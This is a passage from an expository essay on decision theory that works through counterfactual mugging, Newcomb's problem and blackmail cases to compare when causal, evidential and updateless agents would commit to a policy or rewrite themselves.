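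A defender of paying can say that paying is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni answers that this is true only under a prior the agent no longer holds, and that using this prior to justify paying assumes what the updateless view has to prove. But someone who insists on present credences also assumes an answer, though a more familiar one. Nesov asks whether giving up the $100 is an example of "winning". The two sides can agree on every payoff and still disagree about that, because they judge winning from different states of knowledge.

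DiGiovanni accepts that it may be reasonable to talk yourself into being updateless beforehand, if binding your later self requires it. He worries that people then apply the idea where they never had an earlier self who would have wanted the commitment, or that they treat a mere intention as a commitment and accept the loss without having earned the benefit.

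## Newcomb's boxes: predictions made before the change

In counterfactual mugging, an agent can learn how the coin fell before Omega has read anything. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden fact is what box B holds, which Omega determines by reading the agent. If the box is opaque, the agent learns what was in it only after choosing, so the informational cutoff never applies. The causal cutoff can still apply, which raises the question of whether a causal agent should give its successor an exception for predictions that Omega made before the rewrite.

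### An exception for earlier predictions

Schwarz says it is uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But suppose Omega reads a causal agent's code at 6:59 and the agent cannot rewrite itself until 7:00.

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky says that a causal agent able to modify itself would adopt a "crippled and inelegant" version of his timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT. A TDT agent chooses as though it controlled the output of its computation wherever that computation runs, so it takes one box no matter when Omega looked. The modified causal agent would take one box if Omega looked after 7:00 and both boxes if Omega looked earlier.

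In an online exchange with Yudkowsky, a commenter saw no causal reason for the second half of that rule. Omega is a superb predictor, so at 6:59 it already knows that the agent will rewrite itself at 7:00 and one-box from then on. At 7:00 the agent is choosing between two programs, plain TDT and TDT with an exception for early predictions, rather than between boxes. The commenter added that every TDT agent developed from something that did not follow TDT, just as an adult may follow a theory she didn't understand as a child.

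Yudkowsky replied that the exception earns the agent an extra $1,000. Let *b* be the agent's probability that box B is full. Nothing the agent does at 7:00 can cause *b* to change. Without the exception, the agent expects *b* × $1,000,000, and with it, *b* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is more whatever *b* is. An agent that thought "but Omega knows I will change my code" would be treating its rewrite as a cause of the box's contents, which Omega had already decided. Yudkowsky argued that such an agent was never following CDT and would have taken one box without any rewrite.

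If Omega is 99% accurate, agents that leave out the exception average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while agents that include it average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Yudkowsky objects that the causal calculation makes poor forecasts, because someone who took it literally would take both boxes and still expect to find the million as often as the average player does. But a causal agent can keep its forecast separate from its comparison of options. It can expect about $11,000 and still include the exception, because it thinks it would get $1,000 less by leaving the exception out.

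Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, uses a simpler case to explain why the larger average is tempting. Two boxes always hold the same amount, $100 each if a predictor expected you to take the left one and $10 each if it expected you to take the right. An evidential agent values the left box $90 more than the right. A causal agent is indifferent, because switching boxes never changes what you get. Gallow thinks people who prefer the left box confuse control over what they believe with control over what is true. He suggests imagining that you can see inside the boxes while a friend chooses, in which case you would see no reason for your friend to prefer either one. Likewise, an onlooker who could see into box B at 7:00 would want the agent to include the exception, whether the box was full or empty. Yudkowsky would answer that agents who include it nearly always have an empty box.

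The commenter eventually traced the disagreement to how CDT should handle self-modification, which its usual form doesn't cover. The commenter had assumed that the old algorithm would not try to micromanage the new one's decisions. The discussion ended without a resolution, and the commenter said that the matter needed a more precise language than English.

Suppose the agent can't write exceptions and must either keep CDT or adopt TDT whole. Let *h* be the probability it assigns to Omega not having looked yet in the Newcomb's problem it will face. If Omega hasn't looked, adopting TDT raises the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%, which is worth $980,000. Whether or not Omega has looked, adopting TDT means giving up the $1,000 in box A. The agent should therefore adopt TDT if *h* × $980,000 is more than $1,000, which is true when *h* is above 1/980. So the commenter is right about a causal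 agent with only these two options, unless it is almost certain that Omega has already looked. Yudkowsky is right if the agent can write any program it likes, which is the usual assumption about self-modification.

The same threshold applies to a successor that has the exception but can't tell when Omega looked. It takes one box if the chance that Omega looked after the rewrite is more than 1 in 980. Clock time is also a crude way to define the exception. If Omega looks at 9:00 but reads a backup made at 6:00, the rewrite doesn't affect what Omega finds, so a careful causal agent would want the exception to apply.

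### The paperclip maximiser's choice

A later online discussion returned to the question with a causal agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. At 7am, the agent can stay in control or hand over to one of two successors. The first follows logical decision theory (a family that includes UDT and FDT) for correlations formed after 7am and CDT for those formed earlier. The second follows logical decision theory throughout. Arbital describes Son-of-CDT as the first of these successors.

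One participant expected the agent to choose the unrestricted successor. In a Newcomb-like problem whose correlations formed before 7am, that successor would win more resources and so make more paperclips, and the agent can get this result only by building it. The participant accepted that a causal agent would never commit *itself* to acting on those earlier correlations, but did not think this determined what sort of successor it would build.

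Another participant answered that this is true only in a special sense of "cause". CDT ranks options by what they would bring about if earlier predictions were uncorrelated with later events. The unrestricted successor probably does find a full box, but that is because Omega foresaw it, and building the successor doesn't fill the box. If the contents are held fixed, the restricted successor gets the same box plus $1,000.

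The reply also denied that building a successor differs from changing oneself. An agent that can rewrite itself is in effect a series of agents, each choosing the next, and CDT treats acts inside the agent's head the same as acts outside it. If the agent should build an unrestricted successor, it should also rewrite itself into one, which the first participant had already ruled out. The first participant then admitted assuming that switching on a successor would make Omega update its prediction and put the million in the box. If Omega does that, its final reading comes after the change, and a causal agent does not need the exception.

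An unrestricted successor is also not always the best one to build when others will read it afterwards. In the discussion of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Wei Dai describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 5 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Omega has two TDT players, and you submit a third program, which they can read. Omega then picks two of the three to play, without telling them whom they face. A causal program will defect. Each TDT player is equally likely to face your program or the other TDT player, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. It therefore cooperates, and your program gets 6, whereas a TDT program would have got 5. Even someone who follows TDT therefore seems to have reason to submit a causal agent.

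Yudkowsky replied that these players respond to *how* the submitted program decides, while his claims for TDT covered only problems where the payoff depends on what the program decides. He also suggested that the players might defect whenever someone submits a causal program, to discourage the trick. Neither he nor Dai could say who would get to fix a strategy first, which Yudkowsky called an open problem.

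### What the exception is worth

A causal agent will include the exception only if it gains more than it costs. Let *e* be the chance that the successor will play a Newcomb game in which Omega looked before the rewrite, and let *c* be the cost of including the exception in dollars. The agent should include it if

*e* × $1,000 > *c*.

This condition does not include the million, because a causal agent considers the early prediction equally likely to be favourable either way. If *e* is 1 in 10,000, the exception is worth only ten cents.

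The costs might easily be higher than that. Somebody has to write and check the extra code, and the successor has to work out what its own creation could have influenced, which may be hard. The exception could also make others trust the successor less. Suppose a business partner will inspect the successor after 7:00, and there is a 1% chance that the exception will make the partner turn down a deal worth $50,000. The exception then costs $500 on average and is worth including only if *e* is above one half. A causal agent has to count this loss, since the rewrite would cause the partner's reaction.

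Charging for the exception can leave the agent better off, even though it never pays the fee. Suppose the agent is sure that Omega has already looked, and an engineer wants $1,001 to install the exception. The agent refuses to pay, so its successor will take one box. If Omega knew about the fee, it probably foresaw this and put in the million, so agents in this position average $990,000. If the exception had been free, the agent would have included it and averaged $11,000, about $979,000 less. Critics of CDT will find this absurd. A causal theorist can reply that the fee only changed what Omega expected, and that predictors can reward any behaviour they like.

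### The transparent box

When box B is transparent, Omega fills it if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only box B if it saw that the box was full. Suppose Omega gets this right 99% of the time. The agent can take one box or two whether B is full or empty, so it has four policies.

| Policy | Chance that box B is full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Only B if it is full, both if it is empty | 99% | $990,010 |
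| Only B in either case | 99% | $990,000 |
| Both in either case | 1% | $11,000 |
| Both if B is full, only B if it is empty | 1% | $10,010 |

An agent that always takes both boxes usually finds B empty and leaves with the $1,000 in box A. One time in a hundred, Omega wrongly fills B and the agent gets $1,001,000. Its average is

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $990 + $10,010 = $11,000.

MacDermott and colleagues give the same total, although their footnote counts the lucky case as $1,000,000 instead of $1,001,000, which would lower the average to $10,990. Their figure of $990,010 for an agent committed to taking only box B when it is full includes $10 from the rare case in which Omega wrongly leaves B empty and the agent takes both boxes.

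The commitment pays even if Omega predicts only slightly better than a coin toss. If Omega is right with probability *q*, the committed agent expects $1,000 + $999,000*q* and an agent that always takes both boxes expects $1,001,000 − $1,000,000*q*. The committed agent expects more when *q* is above about 50.03%. If B is opaque, the threshold is 50.05%, because an agent committed to taking only B can't see when it is empty and take the $1,000 instead.

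Omega's rule has to be worded carefully because of the policy in the last row. In some versions of the problem, Omega fills box B if it predicts that the agent will one-box, and the rule doesn't mention what the agent sees. An agent with the last policy would then make every forecast wrong, because it would take both boxes if Omega predicted one-boxing and filled B, and take one if Omega predicted two-boxing and left B empty. Meacham dealt with this by banning such policies. MacDermott and colleagues instead make the forecast depend on the agent's decision rule, so that the decision doesn't have to cause the forecast that causes it.

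### Why the informational cutoff comes second

Omega must read the agent, make its forecast and fill the box before the agent can see what is inside. An agent that modifies itself after seeing the contents therefore also does so after the reading. In Newcomb's problem, the informational cutoff cannot constrain the agent unless the causal cutoff already does.

Weighing the box or bribing Omega's assistant to reveal its contents would not get around this, because there is nothing to find out until Omega has filled the box. The argument assumes that Omega follows its rule. If an agent learned in advance that Omega had no million to give, it would see no point in committing, even before the reading, but the game would then no longer be Newcomb's problem.

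An agent may therefore get its chance to commit at any of three stages. The table compares a commitment to take only a full box B with a policy of always taking both. As before, *b* is the agent's probability that B is full.

| Stage | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega has not read the agent | commits (+$979,010) | commits (+$979,010) | one-boxes on seeing B full |
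| Omega has read it, box unseen | declines (−$1,000 × *b*) | commits (+$979,010) | one-boxes on seeing B full |
| Agent has seen B full | declines (−$1,000) | declines (−$1,000) | one-boxes |

Before the reading, the causal and evidential agents both commit, for the same reasons as in counterfactual mugging. The updateless agent needs no commitment at any stage.

Once Omega has read a causal agent, the agent treats the boxes' contents as fixed. The two policies lead to different acts only if B is full, so the commitment costs the agent $1,000 × *b* on average, where *b* is the probability that B is full. If the agent expects Omega to have foreseen that it would take both boxes, *b* is 0.01 and the cost is only $10, but the agent still sees no gain from committing. An exception for early predictions is therefore worth much less to this agent if the box is transparent, at $10 per such game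 instead of $1,000, so even a small cost could lead the agent to leave the exception out.

After seeing the million, both agents regard the commitment as a loss of $1,000. Few agents see the million without having already committed, because Omega leaves box B empty for 99% of those that would take both. If the agent sees an empty box instead, committing doesn't change its payoff in this game, since it will take both boxes anyway.

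### Committing before looking

At the middle stage, Omega has made its prediction and filled the boxes, but the evidential agent hasn't looked inside and still wants to bind itself. Its policy is evidence about what is in box B until it sees the contents. The agent can foresee that if it looks while still free to choose, it will take both boxes even if the million is there. Omega will probably have foreseen this too, so being free to choose is evidence that B is empty. Remaining free is worth $11,000 to the agent and binding itself is worth $990,010, so it would pay up to $979,010 to be bound.

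Playing with the blindfold that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is worth $990,000 to an evidential agent. That is $10 less than binding itself and looking, because a bound agent that looks can still take the $1,000 if B is empty.

However, the agent need not avoid all news of the contents. Suppose a friend peeks into box B and says that it is full. The friend is right 99% of the time, and the friend's mistakes are independent of Omega's. If the agent doesn't commit, Omega's accuracy suggests that B is empty and the friend's report suggests that it is full. These cancel out, leaving a 50% chance of the million, so not committing is worth $501,000. If the agent commits, both suggest that B is full, and committing is worth about $999,900, so the agent should still commit.

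The agent will decline only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the million is there even supposing it takes both boxes. That means odds of 999 to 1 in favour of a full box, when Omega's record alone gives odds of 99 to 1 against. The friend would have to be wrong less than about once in 99,000 times (999 × 99). So the informational cutoff sets in gradually here too, and a good look at the box will usually be enough to reach it.

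### News from the future

The ordering argument assumes that the agent learns about the box from something the box has already affected. Gallow discusses agents who might have foreknowledge, meaning beliefs about the future that are caused by the future events themselves. Foreknowledge comes from an oracle, such as a time traveller or someone with a crystal ball, who perceives the future as other people remember the past. Gallow says that even someone who thinks this is impossible may accept that an agent could reasonably take the possibility seriously.

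Suppose the oracle tells the agent on Monday that box B will be full on Friday. The agent can modify itself on Tuesday, and Omega does not read the agent until Wednesday. The agent then learns that the box will be full before it modifies itself, and Omega reads it afterward. Newcomb's problem otherwise rules out this order.

If the oracle is as reliable as the friend would need to be, an evidential agent treats the million as certain and declines to commit. The informational cutoff then limits what the agent can commit to, while the causal cutoff does not apply.

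A causal agent may do the opposite. Lewis thought that cases of foreknowledge were "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems", but Gallow argues that they pose no new problem for CDT. In one of Gallow's examples, Santa has left a toy for either you or your sister and a lump of coal for the other. You can put a decorative sticker on either gift, and an oracle says that the gift you will put it on contains the toy. The sticker has no effect on what Santa packed, though you may be tempted to put it on your own gift. If you do and find the toy, your sister's gift would still have contained coal had you put the sticker on hers. Gallow therefore does not hold the oracle's words fixed when considering what would have happened if you had chosen differently.

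The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's boxes. If the causal agent did not commit on Tuesday, Omega would read a different program on Wednesday and would probably leave the box empty, in which case the oracle would have given different news on Monday. Provided Omega's occasional errors are a matter of chance, the agent should therefore commit, even though it already knows that the box will be full. This reverses the usual case, where Omega has already read the agents but they have not yet looked in the box, and the evidential agent commits while the causal agent declines.

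Omega does not ordinarily have foreknowledge in Gallow's sense, because its forecast comes from the agent's code and not from the later choice. If Omega could see the future, choosing one box would cause Omega to have put the million in it. A causal agent would then take one box without rewriting itself, and an exception for predictions made at 6:59 would cost the agent the million.

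## Extortion: threats prepared before the agent could commit

Newcomb's predictor rewards agents that will leave $1,000 behind, whereas an extortionist uses predictions to find agents that will pay. An agent therefore gains by being one that isn't worth threatening. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the AI system must pay the researcher $100 million or lose at least $150 million to the virus. Soares and Fallenstein assume for simplicity that having an agent's source code lets the researcher predict it perfectly.

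### Committing before the theft

Once the virus is out, a causal or evidential agent pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so will threaten either agent. The researcher won't threaten an agent that would refuse to pay, so that agent loses nothing.

A causal agent that learns of the theft in advance can therefore protect itself by rewriting itself to refuse before the researcher copies its code. The rewrite will cause the researcher to expect a refusal and hold the virus back. By Soares and Fallenstein's figures, both this agent and an evidential agent should be willing to pay up to $100 million for the chance to commit.

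The agent has to keep its commitment after a threat arrives. The philosopher Pruss (2015) considers a blackmail victim called Patrick who adopts a policy of never paying. When the demand comes, Patrick would do better to drop the policy, and a blackmailer who foresees this will threaten him anyway. Pruss describes this as basically the story of Retro Blackmail, but a causal agent in Retro Blackmail sees no reason to make the commitment in the first place, whereas Patrick has good reason to make his but cannot keep it.

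Pruss's own remedy is to model a commitment as a change in what the agent values, which resembles Schwarz's proposal to change what an agent cares about. In Schwarz's example, Stormy has found out about an indiscretion of Donald's and is considering demanding hush money. If Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin them both than pay, refusing is rational for him even under CDT, and Stormy has no reason to make the demand. In Counterfactual Blackmail, refusing costs $50 million more than paying, so the system would have to be willing to lose more than $50 million to avoid giving in. It would then not be tempted to drop its policy, because it would most want to refuse at the time.

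Under FDT, an agent can refuse blackmail without a binding device or a change of values. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an FDT agent holding a blackmail letter would not want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay, because an agent that made this exception would attract more blackmail.

Schwarz, who thinks a victim should pay once the demand has arrived, also has a more technical complaint. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that refuses never receives a threat, so FDT rates the act of refusing by looking only at situations in which the agent has nothing to refuse. This is a reasonable way to rate a policy, since a deterrent that works never has to be carried out, but it is odd for rating an act, which is what the person holding the letter has to choose.

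### The code the researcher already has

In Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code when the agent gets the chance to rewrite itself. No threat has arrived yet, so the informational cutoff does not apply. A causal agent still turns down a free patch that would make it refuse blackmail.

Soares and Fallenstein spell out the agent's reasoning. The researcher will check whether an instance of the agent, reconstructed from the original code, accepts the patch when offered it. The agent cannot affect that instance's choice. If the instance accepts, the researcher will make no threat, whatever the agent does now. If it declines, the researcher will make the threat, and an agent that has accepted the patch will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. The agent therefore concludes that the patch might do harm, and sees no way for it to do good.

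Let *s* be the agent's probability that the instance will decline the patch. By causal reasoning, the agent expects to lose

with the patch: *s* × $150 million

without it: *s* × $100 million.

The difference, *s* × $50 million, is the most the agent would pay to avoid being patched. In a footnote, Soares and Fallenstein say that it might pay $49 million, which is just below the $50 million limit when *s* is 1. The agent would then pay the researcher $100 million, for a total of $149 million, which is slightly better than losing $150 million.

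They add that *s* can consistently be 1. An agent that expects the instance to decline will decline too, and the instance, reasoning in the same way, will do what the agent expected. The agent therefore correctly predicts that the researcher will threaten it, and pays $49 million to make the threat cheaper to meet. An agent disposed to accept the patch would have kept the whole $149 million.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causal agent would decline the patch even if offered it before the theft, as long as it expected the researcher to steal the original version. The causal cutoff is the moment somebody saved the version that the researcher will read, which may be long before the researcher reads it. An agent therefore stays exposed for as long as its old backups exist. Son-of-CDT has the same weakness because it still ignores correlations that existed before it modified itself,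 as a comment on *Can you control the past* observes.

Adding pride, a distaste for giving in to threats, would not help the agent at this stage either. That is also a modification, and by the agent's present values it would cost $50 million if the threat came. Pride protects an agent from this researcher only if the designers put it into the original program.

Nothing the researcher does stops the agent from accepting the patch, so it isn't cheating to go back to a version of the agent that no longer exists. The agent declines because it has concluded that accepting would come too late to matter. An evidential agent with the same information expects the instance to choose as it does, so it calculates that the patch saves $100 million and accepts. The two agents agree about what the researcher has read and how well the researcher predicts, and disagree only about whether that makes it too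 late for accepting to matter.

An updateless agent does not need the patch. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a version of UDT that chooses by searching for mathematical proofs. The agent has a description of its own program and of its environment, and lists the possible outcomes from best to worst: losing nothing, losing $100 million, losing $150 million. Starting with the best, it looks for a proof that one of its policies leads to that outcome. It finds a proof for refusing, so it refuses. It finds none for paying, because if its program outputs "pay", the researcher will calculate that it does and make the threat.

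The procedure needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, which no real machine has. Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of the best policy and admit that it fails when the agent cannot prove what its policies lead to.

### Paying for good news

In Evidential Blackmail, the AI system has invested in a company and has heard rumours about its chief executive. It assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would force the executive to resign and cost the system $150 million. An honest researcher, who again has the system's code, finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the system would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message if and only if either there is no scandal and the system would pay, or there is a scandal and the system would refuse. The message explains this arrangement and asks for the money, but it makes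 no threat and doesn't reveal which of the two cases holds.

| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | no message, loses $150 million | message, loses $100 million |
| Agent that would refuse | message, loses $150 million | no message, loses nothing |

An agent that would refuse expects to lose 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. An agent that would pay expects to lose the same $0.6 million plus 0.996 × $100 million, or $100.2 million altogether.

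An evidential agent that thinks about this in advance will commit to refusing. Its policy gives no evidence about whether there is a scandal, so the chance of a scandal is 0.4% either way, and refusing saves $99.6 million on average. It doesn't matter to the agent whether the researcher has already read its code.

If the message arrives first, the evidential agent pays. Once it has the message, it treats paying as conclusive evidence that there is no scandal and refusing as conclusive evidence that there is one, so it expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses. It would now turn down the commitment that was worth $99.6 million to it before the message came. A causal agent refuses at either stage without having to bind itself, because it knows that paying has no effect on the scandal.

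So only the informational cutoff limits the agent here, though less obviously than in counterfactual mugging. The agent has learned that the researcher sent a message, but not whether there is a scandal. The message rules out the world in which refusing helps the agent, where there is no scandal and the researcher leaves the agent alone. In the remaining worlds, the researcher's rule makes the agent's act correlated with the scandal, although neither affects the other.

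News about the scandal itself weakens the commitment much less. Suppose the rumours grow until the agent thinks a scandal is 90% likely, before any message arrives. A commitment to refuse still saves $100 million in the other 10% of cases, or $10 million on average. According to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an agent in this position should make itself updateless relative to the credences it has when it modifies itself. With those credences, it would still choose to refuse, provided it modifies itself before the message arrives.

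Yudkowsky and Soares retell the case with a homeowner who has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000, and who receives a letter asking for $1,000. They use it to show why the tickle defence cannot help here. The letter links an evidential agent's act to the termites however well the agent knows itself, so the agent pays even if it already knows that it will.

Both CDT and FDT tell the homeowner to refuse, but for different reasons. Suppose she has termites and has received the letter. Under CDT, if she had paid, she would still have had the letter and the termites and would also have lost $1,000. That would mean a predictor she knows to be perfect had made a mistake. Under FDT, if she had paid, the letter would never have come.

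In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling this blackmail, because the letter writer did not put the termites there and won't do anything to a homeowner who refuses. In the other two cases, refusing prevents the harm by removing the researcher's reason to threaten it. Here, a homeowner who refuses is as likely to suffer the harm as anyone else, and saves only the money they would have paid for the good news.

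The case is also a problem for Schwarz's comparison of how payers and refusers fare once they have received a demand, which favours causal agents in ordinary blackmail. Among agents that receive the researcher's message, payers lose $100 million and refusers lose $150 million, so evidential agents do better than causal ones by this measure. A causal theorist will say that the comparison is unfair, because every refuser who got the message already had a scandal and no payer did. That is a good answer, but it means that the causal theorist's case for paying in ordinary blackmail has to rest on what the payment causes, not on how the recipients fare.

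The extortion also works on an evidential agent only if the researcher is extremely accurate. Scandals are so rare that even a modest error rate would send many messages to refusers who face no scandal. If the researcher is equally accurate about payers and refusers, and errs independently of whether there is a scandal, the evidential agent pays only if the researcher is right more than about 99.8% of the time. At 99%, a refuser who gets a message has only about a 28% chance of a scandal, so refusing costs about $43 million on average, while paying costs over $100 million.

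Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, suggests another way the evidential agent could escape the blackmail. The agent may be the researcher's simulation, and a simulated agent would see the message whether or not there was a scandal, so the message is weaker evidence than it seemed. Treutlein says this kind of uncertainty makes an agent's reasoning "more updateless". The agent again gives some weight to the world in which refusing prevents the message, so the informational cutoff becomes less strict. This argument faces the same difficulties as the simulation argument in counterfactual mugging.

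### What it means for a threat to be fixed

In Retro Blackmail, no one, including the researcher, can call the virus back after its release. In Mechanical Blackmail, a similar case from Yudkowsky and Soares, the blackmailer starts a program that she cannot stop. Once a threatener has committed in this way, whether the victim's policy can make a difference depends on why the threatener made the threat.

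If a saboteur releases the virus against every trading system without looking at anybody's code, an agent's policy of paying or refusing neither causes the threat nor provides evidence about it. The threat is therefore fixed under every theory. Even an updateless agent pays, because on any prior, a policy of paying costs $100 million against this saboteur and a policy of refusing costs $150 million.

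The researcher in Retro Blackmail acts on a forecast that the agent cannot causally change but that is still correlated with what the agent will do. If the agent were the kind that accepts the patch, the researcher would have seen that in the original code. To know whether a threat is fixed in the saboteur's sense, the agent should ask whether the threatener would have threatened an agent that refuses.

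| Source of the threat | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatener threatens everyone | beyond reach | beyond reach | beyond reach |
| Forecast from code read after the change | within reach | within reach | within reach |
| Forecast from older code, no threat received yet | beyond reach | within reach | within reach |
| Forecast, threat received before the agent could commit | beyond reach | beyond reach | within reach |

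The last column is for UDT and FDT. Under updateless CDT, which pays in Retro Blackmail, an agent cannot commit against the third kind of threat. Nobody in the debate disputes the top two rows. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* uses blackmail as a plain example because the two sides agree that someone who can commit before the blackmailer makes a prediction should do so, but disagree about what to do if the demand comes first.

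The saboteur's case is more complicated if the saboteur threatens everyone for a reason, such as a survey showing that most victims pay. One agent's answer would hardly have changed the survey's result, so for most purposes the threat is as fixed as before. But if thousands of systems run the same program, an evidential or updateless agent may regard its own choice as determining how all of them would have answered. In that case, the saboteur has responded to the agent's policy without having heard of the agent.

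Threateners also commit to a rule for responding to the victim's choice, not only to the threat. *The Blackmail Equation* lists what a baron needs to blackmail a countess. He has to act after she decides whether to pay, so that only he can respond to the other's choice. He also has to commit to his rule in advance, and she has to believe him. In the version with two AI systems, they exchange source code, and only the baron may choose a rule that depends on the other side's decision. That restriction accounts for much of his advantage. If the countess could also adopt a rule that depended on his, the outcome might depend on who settled their rule first.

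### A mixture of threateners

An agent may not know whether it faces someone like the researcher or someone like the saboteur. The following calculation, which is not in Soares and Fallenstein's paper, extends their figures to that case.

Suppose a successor will meet one threatener. With probability *c*, the threatener reads the successor's code after the change and spares it if it would refuse. Otherwise, the threatener makes the threat regardless. The successor cannot tell which kind it has met, so it has to treat every demand alike. If it pays, everyone threatens it and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, only the indiscriminate threateners make their threat, and it expects to lose (1 − *c*) × $150 million. It should refuse if

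(1 − *c*) × 150 < 100,

which is true when *c* is above 1/3.

Yudkowsky and Soares do a closely related calculation for Mechanical Blackmail, where the demand is for $1,000 and the harm is $1,000,000. If their blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay, a refuser expects to lose $900, which is less than the demand, so an FDT agent refuses. They say it would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%, but this must be a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% a refuser's expected loss is only $110. A blackmailer who threatens a refuser by mistake does the same damage as one who never looked, so the two calculations have the same form. In general, the successor should refuse if *c* > 1 − (demand / harm).

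Small demands are therefore harder to resist than large ones. If the threatened harm is $150 million, a successor facing a demand for $140 million should refuse if 7% of threateners would spare a refuser. If the demand is for $10 million, it should refuse only if more than 93% would.

The successor has to keep refusing even when refusing looks plainly foolish. Threateners who read its code never threaten a refuser, so any threat it does receive must come from someone who threatens regardless. When the virus arrives, the successor could work this out and see that paying would save $50 million and encourage nobody. But if it would pay for that reason, the threateners who read its code would see this and threaten it too, and it could no longer infer that a threat came from someone who threatens regardless.

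If the successor can tell the two kinds of threatener apart, it can refuse the readers, who will then leave it alone, and pay everyone else. It then expects to lose (1 − *c*) × $100 million. Whenever both kinds exist, this is less than it would expect to lose by paying everyone or refusing everyone.

| *c* | Always pay | Always refuse | Pay only indiscriminate threateners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $100 million | $120 million | $80 million |
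| 1/3 | $100 million | $100 million | $67 million |
| 0.5 | $100 million | $75 million | $50 million |
| 0.8 | $100 million | $30 million | $20 million |

The causal and evidential agents disagree again when some threateners forecast from older code. Suppose that out of every ten threateners, one reads the new code, six forecast perfectly from the original, and three never look. A causal agent thinks it can influence only the one who reads the new code. It calculates that refusing saves 0.1 × $100 million = $10 million and costs at least 0.3 × $50 million = $15 million, and more if the six are going to threaten it too. So it commits to paying, receives a threat from whichever threatener it meets, and loses $100 million. An evidential agent also counts the six who forecast from the original code, which makes seven. It commits to refusing and expects to lose 0.3 × $150 million = $45 million.

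If both successors can tell all three kinds apart, the causal agent's successor refuses only the one that reads the new code, and expects to lose $90 million. It pays those who read older code, which corresponds to the exception a causal agent would write for early predictions in Newcomb's problem. The evidential agent's successor pays only the three that never look, and expects to lose $30 million.

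These gains last only while the successor's way of telling threateners apart is hard to fool. If a reader of the code can pass for someone who threatens regardless, it will see that the successor pays such people and imitate them to get paid. When every reader can do this, the successor again loses $100 million, and with *c* at one half it would have lost only $75 million by refusing everyone. It should therefore ignore any sign of indiscriminate commitment that a reader could easily fake.

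A reader could also stop pretending and actually bind itself to threaten everyone. Each victim who pays gives the threatener $100 million, but each refusal costs it $150 million because it has to release the virus. Even a risk-neutral threatener therefore profits only if more than 60% of victims pay. But a threatener who expects victims to give in to such a commitment has a reason to make it before they commit to refusing, and the victims have a reason to commit before the threatener does.

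## Mathematical facts and the timing of commitment

In the cases so far, the agent learned the decisive fact from outside, by hearing how a coin fell, looking into a box or receiving a threat. An agent can also work a fact out. If the fact follows from what the agent already knew, it is hard to say when the informational cutoff occurs.

### Mugging on a digit of pi

Nesov adapted counterfactual mugging to mathematical facts in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). Omega has worked out that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. Because 8 is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been even.

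An agent that hasn't calculated the digit has no more reason to expect it to be even than odd. If it can bind itself before Omega reads it, committing to pay is worth the same $4,950 as with a fair coin. But the digit could never have come out differently. Standard probability theory gives probability one to everything that follows from a certainty, so an agent that is certain of the definition of pi should be certain of every digit. By that standard, the agent was past the informational cutoff from the moment it existed.

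No real agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, so which side of the cutoff it is on depends on the computations it has run by the time it modifies itself. Two agents with identical observations can therefore be on opposite sides, and an agent can often choose when to cross.

It may also cross gradually. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, an agent faces a large, random-looking number that may be prime, and the question is how many rules of thumb about primes it should apply before it decides. Suppose the number is near 10¹⁰⁰, and Omega pays $10,000 if it is prime, provided the agent would pay $100 if it is not. About one number in 230 of that size is prime, which is below the 1 in 101 at which committing becomes worthwhile if Omega predicts perfectly. If the agent sees from the last digit that the number is odd, the chance doubles to 1 in 115, which is still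 too low. If it then finds that 3 doesn't divide the number, the chance rises to about 1 in 77 and it should commit. If it kept testing divisors, it might find a factor, and the chance would then be zero.

A participant in the same discussion points out that an agent too weak to find the answer also can't prove that the answer is hard to find, so it can't rule out that the answer is a few steps away. The reply is that the agent doesn't need a proof, because it can judge from experience which calculations tend to be long.

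Computation can make the informational cutoff apply in Newcomb's problem even when box B is opaque. In the variant called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can run the predictor's program, so it knows what box B holds before it chooses. If it takes both boxes whenever it knows the contents, even a weak predictor can foresee this and leave box B empty. The agent would do better to commit to a choice before running the program. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) achieves this by having an early stage of the agent's reasoning, before the forecast is known, select the policy that later stages follow.

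### Choosing what to compute later

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) considers an AI that has to write its own successor. The AI cannot calculate the millionth digit of pi, but the successor will be able to, and Omega will approach it with the usual offer. The AI only has to decide whether the successor should pay if asked. Telling it to pay amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that would take this bet should write a successor that pays, even if the digit is by then as obvious to the successor as 2 + 2 = 4.

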